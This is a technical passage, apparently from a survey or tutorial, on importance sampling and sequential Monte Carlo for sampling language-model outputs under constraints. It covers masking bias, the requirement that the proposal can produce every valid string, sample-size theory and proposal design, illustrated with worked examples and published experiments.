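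Loula and colleagues tested the correction by having a small Llama model write database queries, with ten strings per question and a mask for SQL grammar. Average accuracy was 55.9% with masking alone and 59.7% with the weights L₁ × L₂ × …. They then added their check on column names, which they could not build into the mask. Accuracy was 58.1% when they reweighted the masked strings by this check alone, and 61.8% when they multiplied the check by L₁ × L₂ × …. The gains are modest, and Loula and colleagues suggest that masking may distort formal languages less than it distorts ordinary prose.

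Since every L is at most 1, the weight of a masked string is at most its remaining score, so the variance is finite whenever that score is bounded. For a yes-or-no constraint that the mask enforces completely, the weight is L₁ × L₂ × …, which lies between 0 and 1. A program that accepts each masked string with this probability, and otherwise rejects it, samples from the posterior exactly. Its acceptance rate is the average weight, Z, so it needs 1/Z drafts on average, as many as rejection sampling without a mask. Importance sampling returns a string after a fixed number of drafts, but its output is biased when that number is small.

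The same formula appeared in physics in the 1950s, when Rosenbluth and Rosenbluth simulated polymers as self-avoiding walks, paths on a grid that never visit a point twice. Steps chosen at random soon run into the existing path, so their program chose only among free neighbouring points. *PERM*, a later paper on simulating polymers, explains that this favours compact shapes, in which few neighbouring points are free. To correct for this, the program multiplied the weight at each step by the number of free points.

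On a square grid, the first step has four choices and the next two have three each. The fourth step usually has three choices too, which gives a weight of 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108. But if the first three steps form a U, the fourth has only two, and the weight is 72. A U occurs 2/9 of the time, so the average weight is 7/9 × 108 + 2/9 × 72 = 100. This is the number of self-avoiding walks of four steps, which corresponds to Z.

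A walk that takes only legal steps can still reach a point with no free neighbours. *From Rosenbluth Sampling to PERM* (2012) notes that the method produces much longer walks than blind sampling, but the share of walks that avoid getting trapped still shrinks exponentially with length. According to *Monte Carlo Methods for the Self-Avoiding Walk*, the method did worse in numerical tests on long walks than a simpler one that forbids only immediate reversals and discards walks that cross themselves. So a proposal that obeys more of the constraint is not necessarily more efficient.

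### Advantages over masking, filtering and training

Importance sampling works with any score that a program can compute for a finished string. In *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026) write their scores as short Python programs so that teachers can read and change them. One program parses the sentence and checks whether "enjoy" is linked to a verb ending in "-ing", as in "enjoy swimming". Adding a requirement means writing a new program, but it doesn't require training data or changes to the language model.

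The score can also come from another language model, or from the same model with another prompt. Chan and colleagues looked for names that have high probability under GPT-2 after both "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". This defines a posterior, with the probability after the first prompt as the prior and the probability after the second as the potential. They generated 200 completions and scored them in two ways. Multiplying and rescaling the two probabilities at every token favoured bland phrases such as "a great guy", because each word is fairly likely after both prompts. Multiplying the probabilities of whole strings, as importance weights do, favoured "Carl Sagan". The whole-string scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's probabilities after the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is", compared with 0.09 for the token-level scores.

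Importance sampling also lets a developer change the proposal without changing the target. The developer can add instructions to the proposal's prompt, fine-tune it or tighten its mask, and the weighted samples still converge to the same posterior, provided the proposal can produce every string the posterior can. A worse proposal requires more samples. Training alone doesn't include this reweighting, so a model that falls short of the posterior keeps producing strings in the wrong proportions.

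The weighted set can be used to estimate probabilities as well as to choose one string. Chan and colleagues measure accuracy by adding up the normalised weights of the correct answers. This estimates how often a single draw would be correct, with less noise than making one draw. Loula and colleagues add up the weights of outputs that mean the same thing, which estimates the probability of each meaning rather than each wording.

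A developer can also use the estimate of Z to judge whether masking alone is adequate for a prompt. If the average of L₁ × L₂ × … over many masked strings is 0.99, masking can differ from the posterior by only about one percentage point, which is good evidence that it is adequate. If the average is 0.17, as in the running example, the correction may matter a great deal. The developer can also use the estimate to compare proposals for the same target. The average of log Ẑ cannot exceed log Z, so with equal numbers of strings, a higher average generally indicates a better approximation.

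The main drawback of importance sampling is that it generates M strings to return one. Modern hardware reduces the extra time by processing many strings at once. When Chan and colleagues combined two prompts to write JSON with a Llama model, a single string took 1.93 seconds with token-level combination, ten weighted strings took 4.62 seconds and seventy-five took 19.54 seconds. Unlike importance sampling, their sampler also copies and drops partial strings, but most of its computation is running the language model, which both methods require.

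## Which strings the proposal must be able to produce

Importance weights can correct for a string that the proposal writes too often or too rarely, but not for one that it never writes. The proposal must therefore be able to produce every string that has positive posterior probability:

if Q(y) = 0, then p(y)φ(y) = 0

If a string has positive posterior probability but the proposal cannot produce it, its estimated posterior probability is zero however many samples are drawn. Xefteri and colleagues call this a "false zero".

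### Where the proof uses the condition

The proof that the average weight Ẑ is an unbiased estimate of Z multiplies each weight by Q(y), which then cancels. The program only draws strings with Q(y) > 0, so the sum covers only those strings, as Owen makes explicit:

Σ Q(y) × p(y)φ(y)/Q(y) = Σ p(y)φ(y), summed over strings with Q(y) > 0

The right-hand side is Z only if p(y)φ(y) = 0 for every string y that Q cannot produce. If these strings have a total posterior probability of u, Ẑ converges to (1 − u)Z instead. The estimated posterior converges to the true one with these strings removed and the remaining probabilities divided by 1 − u, so the ratios between the remaining probabilities are still correct.

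The error in Ẑ can be very large. In an example from the course slides *Monte Carlo Integration II* (2020), the integral is over all real numbers, but the proposal only draws numbers between −8 and −1. The estimate converges to the integral over that interval, about 0.000015. The full integral is about 0.075, or about 5,000 times as large.

A user who cares about only some of the strings still needs a proposal that can produce all of them. Suppose we want the posterior probability of "cold rain" in the running example, and our proposal produces only strings that start with "cold". The numerator is correct at 0.09, but the denominator also comes out as 0.09 instead of 0.17. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) states that estimates with normalised weights converge to the right value if and only if the proposal covers the whole target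 distribution.

Conversely, it is harmless if the proposal produces strings with zero posterior probability. If the proposal is the prior, 81% of its strings are "cold beer", but these have zero weight and drop out of the estimate. In *Autoregressive Energy Machines*, Nash and Durkan (2019) trained a network to model points on a checkerboard, using importance sampling to estimate the normalising constants. Although a uniform proposal also draws points from the empty squares, it was good enough for the network to reproduce the sharp edges.

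Such draws do waste computation, and sometimes every draw has a weight of zero. In the running example, this happens 16% of the time when the program draws ten strings using the prior as the proposal. Ẑ is then zero and the program has nothing to return, but at least the developer can see that the run failed.

### Why effective sample size misses false zeros

Suppose a developer adds a filter to the masked proposal. For the first word, the filter keeps only the most probable words, stopping once their total probability reaches 0.9. "Cold" reaches this threshold alone, so the program never writes "light". The mask then forces the second word to be "rain". The proposal therefore produces "cold rain" with probability 1, and every sampled string has a weight of 0.09.

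The program therefore estimates Z as 0.09 and gives "cold rain" a probability of 1, however many strings it draws. The same is true with the trained model that wrote only "cold rain".

The usual diagnostic for importance sampling is the effective sample size:

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

It equals M if all M weights are equal, and it is close to 1 if a single string has nearly all the weight. Here is the result for ten strings from each proposal, taking the most likely set for plain masking:

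| Proposal | Weights | Ẑ | Estimated probability of "cold rain" | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | nine of 0.1, one of 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.529 | 4.0 |
| Masking with filter | ten of 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 | 10 |

The filtered proposal gives the wrong answer even though its effective sample size is perfect. Effective sample size only measures how even the weights of the drawn strings are, so strings that the program cannot draw do not affect it.

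Effective sample size helps detect a different problem. Owen estimates the probability that a project with ten tasks takes more than 70 days, using a proposal that makes every task four times as long on average. The effective sample size was only 4.9 for 10,000 simulations, and a single simulation had 43% of the total weight, which correctly showed that the proposal was bad.

To find false zeros, a developer has to check strings that didn't come from the proposal. One way is to compute the proposal's probabilities for strings known to be valid. If Q("light rain") is zero, the proposal is faulty. Another way is to draw strings from the prior and count the valid ones. Out of 500 strings, about 85 will end in "rain", while an estimate of 0.09 would imply 45. This second check only works if the model satisfies the constraint fairly often.

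A filter can remove a much larger share of the posterior than of the prior. The filter on the first word removes 10% of the prior but 47% of the posterior. If scores are at most 1, strings with a total prior probability of ε can have up to ε/Z of the posterior. If the model satisfies a constraint once in a thousand attempts, Z is 0.001, so a filter that removes 0.1% of the prior can remove the whole posterior.

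Logan, Gardner and Singh (2020), in *On Importance Sampling-Based Evaluation of Latent Language Models*, measured the effect of such an omission. They studied models that generate a text together with a hidden structure, such as a syntax tree. The probability of the text is a sum over all possible structures, which is as hard to compute as Z. Summing over only the most probable structures gives a guaranteed lower bound. Logan and colleagues report perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is per token, so the lower bound on probability becomes an upper bound on perplexity.

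For a model with syntax trees, using 100 structures gave a perplexity of 84.3, almost the same as the best estimate from importance sampling, 83.8. For a model that links words to a database of facts, using ten structures gave 152.6, while the best estimate from importance sampling was 29.6. Omitting the other structures therefore lowered the estimated probability by a factor of about five per token.

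### Common causes

Since even a fine-tuned language model gives every token a positive probability, false zeros come from restrictions that developers add to the proposal.

**Truncation.** The filter on the first word was a top-p filter. Top-k sampling, which keeps the k most probable next tokens, can cause false zeros in the same way. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, give the example of a document that starts with "Donald". GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 as the next word, so top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95 removes every alternative. If the user wants a story about Donald Duck, a proposal that uses this filter cannot continue with "Duck". Hewitt and colleagues propose instead a filter that removes a token only if its probability is low both in absolute terms and relative to the other options. This filter also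 sets some probabilities to zero, so it can still cause false zeros.

However, truncation improves the quality of long texts. Hewitt and colleagues describe a language model as a mixture of the true distribution of text and a nearly uniform one. Training heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to a word that then occurs, so the model spreads a little probability over all words, including absurd ones. Truncation removes many of the absurd words.

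A developer who accepts this argument can make truncation part of the prior, as Xefteri and colleagues allow. The strings it removes then truly have zero posterior probability. In the running example, every string from the filtered prior starts with "cold", Z is 0.1, and the posterior probability of "cold rain" is 1. The program returns the same string as before, but now it samples correctly from a different target. The error comes from truncating Q while computing the weights with an untruncated p.

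Developers face the same choice in reinforcement learning, where a model often trains on text that an earlier version of it wrote. *Stale but Stable* (2026) warns that the support condition can fail if the program samples text with top-p but evaluates the model without truncation during training. One solution is to record which tokens top-p kept and apply the same filter in training. The paper's experiments use a simpler solution, which is to turn truncation off.

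**Restricted vocabularies.** Xefteri and colleagues use a proposal that chooses whole words to fill the gaps in a syntax tree. It multiplies the language model's probability for the word's first token by the word's probability given the parts of speech of the current gap and the next, then rescales the result. They estimated the second probability from the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed sentences.

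If this second probability is a simple relative frequency, it is zero for every word that never appears in the Treebank with those two parts of speech. Hewitt and colleagues note that almost all word sequences have a raw count of zero, so developers of models based on these counts smooth them, giving unseen words a small probability. Xefteri and colleagues do not say whether they smoothed their counts. Without smoothing, the proposal has false zeros, because their language model and parser give positive probability to every sentence with the right number of words.

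Their results do not settle the question. When they switched from the prior to this proposal with GPT-2 large, the share of distinct words among sentences for the same tree fell from 0.91 to 0.56. They attribute the repetition to vocabulary restrictions. But a smoothed proposal that strongly favours common words could also cause it, especially as they also reduced the number of particles from 20 to 6. With an instruction-tuned Llama model, the share hardly changed.

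The proposal also raised GPT-2's score for matching the requested tree from 28 to 94 out of 100. Someone who needs one sentence with the right structure may therefore not care about false zeros, but they matter to anyone who wants a representative sample or relies on the guarantee that the output converges to the posterior.

A mask that is too strict prevents the proposal from producing some valid strings. For example, suppose the constraint is that a database accepts a query, and the mask uses a grammar that lacks some of the database's features. The proposal can then never produce queries that use those features. An exact mask is safe because it removes only tokens that cannot lead to a valid string. A mask that permits too much is also safe, because the invalid strings it allows later get a weight of zero.

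A mask can also forbid valid ways of dividing a text into tokens. A model might generate "rain" as one token or as "ra" followed by "in", but a mask may permit only the first. The damage is limited if the mask permits another sequence of tokens that gives the same text. For example, if the model generates "rain" after "light" as one token with probability 0.79 and as two with probability 0.01, the mask removes only one-eightieth of the probability of "light rain". Chan and colleagues define strings as sequences of bytes instead of tokens so that they can combine models with different vocabularies. With this definition, both versions of "rain" are the same string.

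**Length limits.** A limit on the number of tokens gives a false zero to every longer string with positive posterior probability. For the earlier model that writes only the letter "a" and stops with probability 1/2 at each step, a limit of ten letters removes 0.05% of the prior. But if the potential multiplies the score by 1.5 for every letter, it gives longer strings more weight, and the same limit removes 4.2% of the posterior. Xefteri and colleagues' limit is harmless because their syntax tree fixes the number of words, so a sentence of any other length has zero likelihood.

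### The same condition for shaping functions

Sequential Monte Carlo can lose valid strings even if the proposal can generate them. It weights each partial string s by a shaping function ψ(s), an estimate of the expected future score ψ*(s). If ψ(s) is zero, the algorithm drops s along with all its completions. So ψ(s) must be positive whenever s has a completion with positive posterior probability. Xefteri and colleagues call a shaping function that meets this condition admissible.

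Suppose a developer computes ψ in the running example by adding the model's most probable next word and checking whether the result is valid. "Light" becomes "light rain" and scores 1, but "cold" becomes "cold beer" and scores 0. The program therefore drops every string that starts with "cold". It returns "light rain" every time and estimates Z as 0.08, although "cold rain" has 53% of the posterior.

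Replacing the score of 0 with 0.01 makes the function admissible. This is still a poor estimate, because the correct value is 0.1, but the program can now reach the right answer. The program multiplies the weight by ψ("cold") after the first word and divides by it once the string is complete, so any positive value cancels, but 0 doesn't because the program can't divide by it. The shaping function that Xefteri and colleagues use is a product of neural network probabilities, none of which is exactly zero.

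This is a case of a general rule for sequential Monte Carlo. *Sequential Monte Carlo Sampling of Feasible Regions Represented by R-Functions* (2026) uses the method to sample points from irregular geometric regions through a series of intermediate distributions. If one distribution excludes a point, all later ones must too.

### Mixing in a second proposal

A developer can repair a proposal with false zeros by drawing some of the strings from another proposal that has none. Hesterberg calls the result a defensive mixture. Let Q₁ be the proposal with full support, Q₂ the one with false zeros, and λ the share of strings that come from Q₁:

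Q(y) = λQ₁(y) + (1 − λ)Q₂(y)

For each string, the program chooses Q₁ with probability λ and Q₂ otherwise, then samples the whole string from the chosen proposal. It computes the weight p(y)φ(y)/Q(y), where Q(y) = λQ₁(y) + (1 − λ)Q₂(y), so it needs the string's probability under both proposals. If both use the same language model, one pass over the string gives both probabilities.

The prior is a safe choice for Q₁ whatever the potential, since it can produce every string that the posterior can. Masking is more efficient if the mask is exact. Because Q(y) is at least λQ₁(y), each weight is at most 1/λ times what it would be under Q₁ alone. Hesterberg generally uses a λ between 0.1 and 0.5, with higher values for harder problems.

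In one experiment, Hesterberg used 40 draws to estimate the 1% probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.326. Sampling from the normal distribution gave a typical error of 1.6 percentage points. With normalised weights, a proposal centred on 2.326 did worse, with an error of 2.0 points, because it covered the more common values badly. Taking 10% of the draws from the original distribution reduced the error to 0.5 points.

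In the running example, Q₁ is plain masking, Q₂ is the filtered proposal and λ is set to 0.1. The mixture produces "cold rain" with probability 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 and "light rain" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Their weights are 0.09/0.99 = 0.091 and 0.08/0.01 = 8. The expected weight is 0.99 × 0.091 + 0.01 × 8 = 0.17, so Ẑ is unbiased again.

The weights must use the mixture's probability. Owen describes an alternative that divides by the string's probability under whichever proposal generated it. This is also unbiased if each proposal has full support, but its variance is higher. Here, it would give an expected weight of 0.1 × 0.17 + 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.098, and sampling more strings would not correct the error.

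The program should also choose between the proposals once per string instead of once per token. Suppose a valid string contains five tokens that the filter removes. If the program chooses at every token, it has to pick Q₁ at all five, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If it chooses once for the whole string, the probability of picking Q₁ is 0.1.

### Full support is not enough

Even with the mixture, a small set of strings usually gives the wrong answer. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) point out in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that if each draw produces the event of interest with probability q, all n draws miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For "light rain", q is 0.01, so in 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of runs with 20 strings, the program still returns "cold rain" with probability 1 and an effective sample size of 20.

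If "light rain" appears once among the 20 strings, it gets 82% of the total weight, far more than its posterior probability of 47%. The effective sample size then falls to 1.5, although this run is the first to contain both valid strings. To have a 95% chance of drawing "light rain" at least once, we need about 300 strings. Plain masking without the filter would need only 29, so removing the filter would be better in this example.

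A low temperature causes the same difficulty without any truncation. At T = 0.1, the model starts with "light" about once in 3.5 billion strings. The support condition holds, but no practical number of samples would include "light rain".

Temperature also had a large effect in the experiments of Logan and colleagues. For the model that links words to a database of facts, the estimated perplexity was 99.3 at a proposal temperature of 0.5, 29.6 at 1.1 and 3,756 at 5. They changed only the temperature, which does not affect the proposal's support. With enough samples, all three estimates would converge to the same value, but the number needed depends on how well the proposal matches the target.

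Nash and Durkan note that importance sampling underestimates the normalising constant when the proposal covers high-probability regions poorly. Owen gives an example of estimating the probability that at least one of two independent standard normal variables exceeds 6. An adaptive method repeatedly shifts the proposal towards the draws that succeed, until the proposal concentrates on one of the two variables. The resulting estimate is only about half the true probability. The proposal can still draw a value above 6 for the other variable, but only about once in a billion draws.

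## How many samples are needed, and which proposal needs fewest

With full support, the estimates converge to the right values eventually. How long this takes depends mainly on the KL divergence of the posterior from the proposal. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, prove that in many cases a sample of roughly

M ≈ exp(KL(P ‖ Q))

is both necessary and sufficient.

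In the running example, the divergence is 1.77 with the prior as the proposal and 0.45 with masking, so the formula gives 5.9 strings for the prior and 1.6 for masking. Rejection sampling also needs 5.9 drafts on average. Both figures are only a guide to the order of magnitude. Two masked strings are too few, because a program that draws two returns "cold rain" 83% of the time instead of 53%.

### What the theorem says

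Let ρ(y) = P(y)/Q(y), which is the importance weight of y divided by Z, and let K be the average of log ρ(y) over strings drawn from the posterior. K is then KL(P ‖ Q). For any t ≥ 0, a sample of M = exp(K + t) strings satisfies

average of |Ẑ/Z − 1| ≤ e^(−t/4) + 2 √Pr(log ρ(y) > K + t/2)

and a sample of M = exp(K − t) strings satisfies, for any δ between 0 and 1,

Pr(Ẑ/Z ≥ 1 − δ) ≤ e^(−t/2) + Pr(log ρ(y) ≤ K − t/2) / (1 − δ)

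On the right-hand sides, y is a string drawn from the posterior. If log ρ(y) is usually close to K, these probabilities are small for a moderate t. A sample size somewhat above exp(K) then gives an accurate Ẑ, while one somewhat below exp(K) almost always gives an Ẑ that is too low.

Each string drawn adds ρ(y)/M to the ratio Ẑ/Z, which should be close to 1. Most of the posterior mass is on strings with ρ(y) near exp(K). If M is much smaller than exp(K), one such string adds far more than 1. Ẑ/Z still averages 1 over runs, so most runs must contain no such strings.

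Normalising the weights does not help. With exp(K − t) samples, the probability that log ρ(y) is at most K − t/2 for every sampled string is at least 1 − e^(−t/2). When this happens, the normalised estimate assigns all the posterior probability to strings with log ρ(y) at most K − t/2, whatever their true share.

The bounds are far from tight. Suppose the prior is the proposal in the running example, and we want an average error of 10% in Ẑ. Every valid string has the same ρ, so the first bound reduces to e^(−t/4) and guarantees this accuracy with about 59,000 strings. A direct calculation shows that about 310 are enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they tried only to show that the necessary and sufficient sample sizes match on a logarithmic scale, not to find the best error bounds.

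A user may also want to estimate the posterior probability of a rare set of strings with a small relative error. The relevant divergence is then from the proposal to the posterior restricted to this set. For "light rain" under masking, it is −log 0.1 = 2.30, which gives exp(2.30) = 10 strings, the average number of draws needed to see "light rain" once.

### How much the spread matters

The condition on the spread of log ρ matters in practice. Suppose the model writes twenty independent phrases, each with the probabilities of the running example, and every phrase must end in "rain". The divergences of independent parts add up, so with masking as the proposal K is 20 × 0.448 = 8.96, and exp(K) is about 7,800. But log ρ has a standard deviation of 4.6 under the posterior, about half of K.

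Texts with at least ten "light rain" phrases have 48% of the posterior probability, but a masked model generates such a text only about seven times in a million. A sample of exp(K) strings, about 7,800, has about a 95% chance of containing none of these texts, so it usually misses almost half of the posterior. A sample of 100 million strings still has about a two-thirds chance of containing no text with thirteen or more of the phrases, but those texts have only 8% of the posterior probability.

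In November 2026, Beh and colleagues found the exact condition on how fast M must grow as events become rarer. For a series of ever harder problems, such as constraints with smaller and smaller Z, Ẑ/Z converges to 1 if and only if ρ(y)/M converges to zero for strings y drawn from the posterior. This means M has to be so large that no single typical posterior string contributes noticeably to the estimate.

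The theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis does not cover the case where M is within a few standard deviations of exp(K) on the logarithmic scale. According to Beh and colleagues, whether M is large enough in that case depends on the upper tail of log ρ. Let s be the size of the typical fluctuations in log ρ. If these fluctuations have no upper limit relative to s, as with a normal distribution, M must be exp(K + t) with t growing faster than s, so exp(K) samples are not enough. However, if K stays bounded as the problems get harder, any M that grows without limit is enough, even if Z shrinks to zero. A good proposal can therefore need few samples even when the model almost never satisfies the constraint.

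Beh and colleagues also prove that a proposal produces valid strings with probability at least exp(−K). A high probability of valid strings does not imply a small K, because masking always produces valid strings, even when K is large.

### Variance and effective sample size

The traditional way to judge a proposal is by the variance of its weights. The relevant divergence is chi-squared:

χ²(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y)²/Q(y) − 1

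χ² is the variance of w/Z under the proposal, so the average squared error of Ẑ/Z is χ²/M. K is at most log(1 + χ²), because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, uses this inequality to compare the sample sizes that the two divergences imply. The sample size based on 1 + χ² is never smaller than exp(K).

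Effective sample size follows from χ² in two steps. Dividing the numerator and denominator of (Σ w)² / Σ w² by M² gives

(average weight)² / (average squared weight / M) = M × (average weight)² / (average squared weight)

For large M, the average weight approaches Z and the average squared weight approaches Z²(1 + χ²), so the effective sample size approaches

M / (1 + χ²)

With masking as the proposal in the running example, 1 + χ² is 0.529²/0.9 + 0.471²/0.1 = 2.53, so the effective sample size is about 40% of M. With the prior as the proposal, 1 + χ² is 1/Z = 5.9, and the effective sample size is 17% of M because 17% of the strings drawn from the prior end in "rain".

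Chatterjee and Diaconis consider the variance a poor measure of accuracy because a few extremely rare strings with huge weights can dominate it. In the earlier example of a model that writes only the letter "a" and a proposal that stops too soon, exp(K) is only 4/3, but the variance is infinite, so judging by the variance would imply that no sample size is enough.

Sanz-Alonso defends χ² when it is finite. The KL divergence from equal weights of any M weights that add up to 1 is at most log M, reached when one string has all the weight. This divergence should be close to K when importance sampling works, so M must be at least about exp(K). The same argument for χ², whose maximum is M − 1, shows that M must be at least about 1 + χ². The χ² requirement is stricter because the sample must accurately estimate the posterior average of the weight itself, which depends heavily on the rare strings.

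Whether exp(K) or 1 + χ² is the better guide to the required sample size depends on the number of phrases. With twenty phrases, 1 + χ² is about 112 million, which is much closer to the sample size we need than the 7,800 from exp(K). With two hundred phrases, K is 90, and even adding three standard deviations gives only exp(134), far below the exp(185) from 1 + χ². Both are far too large to be practical at that length.

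A program can only estimate these divergences from its own sample, and the estimates fail when the divergences are large, which is when they are most needed. Effective sample size is never below 1, so a sample of 1,000 strings can't give an estimate of 1 + χ² above 1,000, even if the true value is in the millions. For proposals with infinite variance, Sanz-Alonso suggests calculating effective sample size as M divided by the exponential of the weights' KL divergence from equal weights. For the most likely set of ten masked strings in the running example, this gives 6.4, compared with 4.0 for the usual formula. But it also uses only the strings in the sample, so it has the same weakness.

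### Why longer strings can need more samples

The KL divergence between two distributions over strings is a sum over tokens. At each step, we take the divergence between their next-token probabilities and average it over prefixes drawn from the posterior:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ (average over s of KL(P(· | s) ‖ Q(· | s))), summed over steps

No term is negative, so small divergences add up. If the proposal's divergence per token stays constant, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with length. At 0.01 per token, K is 1 for a text of 100 tokens, and three samples may be enough. For 1,000 tokens K is 10, which requires about 22,000 samples, and for 2,000 tokens it is 20, which requires about 485 million.

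But the error does not have to stay constant. Chatterjee and Diaconis analyse random paths across a square grid that go up or right at each step. Each path corresponds to a text of 2n letters, with n U's and n R's. Their proposal chooses each letter with probability 1/2 until it has used one of them n times, then fills the remaining places with the other. This is token masking, applied to a model that picks letters at random. The necessary and sufficient sample size is of the order of √(πn)/4, which is about 3 for texts of 100 letters and 31 for texts of 10,000. The mask usually removes nothing until close to the end, so it can distort the text only a little.

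The twenty phrases differ from the path because each phrase has its own constraint. A long program or a list of database records is more like the phrases, since the mask can distort the distribution again at almost every line.

Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest using their theorem to choose the proposal with the smallest KL(P ‖ Q) from a set of candidates. DPG training minimises this divergence. The divergences that Zhao and colleagues measured in their gap-filling experiment imply that the DPG model would need roughly 130 samples as a proposal and the PPO model roughly 1.3 million, before allowing for the spread of the weights.

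### The best choice of next token

The ideal proposal is the posterior itself. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives a formula for the variance of an importance sampling estimate. Applied to Ẑ, it is

variance of Ẑ = (1/M) × (Σ p(y)²φ(y)²/Q(y) − Z²)

Only the posterior minimises this, and the minimum is zero because every weight then equals Z. But we use a proposal because we can't sample from the posterior directly.

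A more practical goal is to minimise the variance one token at a time. Suppose the program has written the text s and uses a shaping function ψ to estimate future scores. When it adds the token x, it multiplies the weight by

p(x | s) ψ(sx) / (ψ(s) Q(x | s))

Write g(x) for p(x | s)ψ(sx)/ψ(s), so that this factor is g(x)/Q(x | s), and let G be the sum of g(x) over all next tokens. The average of the factor under the proposal is G, which does not depend on Q. Its variance is

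Σ g(x)²/Q(x | s) − G²

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at least G², with equality only if g(x)/Q(x | s) is the same for every token. The variance is therefore zero for one proposal and positive for all others:

Q(x | s) = g(x)/G, which is proportional to p(x | s) ψ(sx)

Chan and colleagues prove this for combinations of language models and call the result the locally optimal proposal. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) credits the general version to Zhao and colleagues.

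The quality of this proposal depends on ψ. If ψ is 1 for every prefix that has a valid completion and 0 otherwise, the proposal is token masking, and the factor G is the total probability of the permitted tokens. Masking is therefore the best proposal when the only information available is which tokens are permitted. If ψ is the exact expected future score ψ*, the proposal is the posterior.

Estimates between these extremes can help a lot. In the running example, suppose a rough estimate of the future score gives 0.2 after "cold" instead of 0.1, and 0.6 after "light" instead of 0.8. The locally optimal proposal then samples "cold" and "light" with probabilities proportional to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, or 75% and 25%. After either word, it always samples "rain". The final weights are 0.09/0.75 = 0.12 for "cold" and 0.08/0.25 = 0.32 for "light", and the effective sample size rises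 from 40% of M to 79%.

Finished strings can have unequal weights even when the proposal is locally optimal. *Power-SMC* (2026) shows this for the target p(y)^α, which favours strings with high probability under the model. The locally optimal proposal is the model at temperature 1/α, and each step multiplies a string's weight by the sum of p(x | s)^α over all next tokens x. This proposal removes the variance that comes from the choice of next token, but the factor still depends on the prefix s. With α = 2 and the prior of the running example, the factor is 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82 after "cold" and 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 after "light".

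The locally optimal proposal also takes more computation, since the program has to evaluate ψ for every possible next token, not just the one it draws. Zhu and Lu prove that with this proposal, the number of particles sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) needs no longer depends on how much a single step can change the score. But they have to estimate the normalising sum G by sampling, which adds to the running time. Estimating G is especially difficult when each step is a whole sentence, because there are too many possible sentences to list.

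Developers can also use a worse proposal that takes less compute. In *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), a small draft model proposes tokens for a larger model, and the ratios of the two models' probabilities become the weights. There is no external constraint, and the only aim is to generate the larger model's text faster.

### Fitting sentences to a syntax tree

Xefteri and colleagues used 301 syntax trees, averaging 8.5 words each, to test how much the proposal matters. A separate parser compared the structure of each generated sentence with the requested tree. The F1 score combines the share of the sentence's phrases that appear in the tree with the share of the tree's phrases that appear in the sentence. A perfect match scores 100.

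They used either the prior or their part-of-speech proposal. The results for GPT-2 large were:

| Method | F1 with the prior as proposal | F1 with the part-of-speech proposal |
|---|---|---|
| One string, no weighting | 12.31 | 82.89 |
| Importance sampling | 21.18 | 91.22 |
| SMC | 28.26 | 93.69 |

The weighted methods used 20 particles with the prior and 6 with the part-of-speech proposal. SMC also copies and drops partial strings, but changing the proposal made more difference. A single unweighted string from the part-of-speech proposal scored almost three times as high as the best result with the prior. Most of the improvement from 12 to 94 came from the proposal, and the weights added about 11 points.

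Xefteri and colleagues attribute the poor results with the prior to the number of particles needed for a good sample, which is proportional to 1/Z. Their other measurements suggest that 20 particles were far too few. With importance sampling from the prior, the median log likelihood of the chosen sentences was −93, and their average log prior probability was −56. With the part-of-speech proposal, the figures were almost 0 and −51. The sum of the two figures is about 99 higher for the part-of-speech proposal, so a typical sentence from it had something like 10⁴³ times the posterior probability, and the 20 sentences from the prior covered hardly any of the posterior.

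A better prompt narrowed the gap. Llama 3 8B, with instructions and five examples, scored 35 without weighting and 64 with importance sampling from the prior. With the part-of-speech proposal, it scored 87 without weighting and 92 with importance sampling. The prompt is part of the prior, so changing it also changes the posterior. But a better prompt makes sentences with the right structure more common, so fewer samples are needed.

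With the part-of-speech proposal and GPT-2 large, F1 rose from 83 to nearly 95 as Xefteri and colleagues added particles, but it improved little after six. This does not show that six particles approximate the posterior well, because F1 only measures whether the sentences have the right structure. A program that always returned the same correct sentence for each tree would get a perfect score.

The loss of diversity is a sign of this problem. Single unweighted strings from the part-of-speech proposal had a distinct-word share of 0.54, compared with 0.90 for strings from the prior. The repetition therefore came from the proposal, and weighting six strings hardly changed it.

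### Looking ahead with automata

The part-of-speech proposal considers only the current gap and the next one. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) look ahead to the end of the string in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*. They compare SMC with ordinary masking as the proposal to SMC with two other proposals.

One of these is a stricter mask, which permits a token only if the program can still finish a valid string within the token limit. An ordinary mask permits any token that could lead to a valid string, however long, so a model that keeps opening brackets may run out of tokens before it closes them. To compute the stricter mask, Dang and colleagues turn the constraint into a finite automaton and work backwards from the end, recording which states can reach an accepting state in the number of tokens that remain. At each step, the program permits only tokens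 that lead to one of these states. It represents the automaton as matrices so that a graphics processor can check the whole vocabulary at once.

The other proposal also considers how likely a valid ending is. As Zhang and colleagues did, Dang and colleagues combine the automaton with a hidden Markov model of the language model's text, which gives next-token probabilities on the condition that the finished string is valid. The proposal mixes these with the language model's own probabilities:

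Q(x | s) is proportional to p(x | s)^a × h(x | s, valid)^(1−a)

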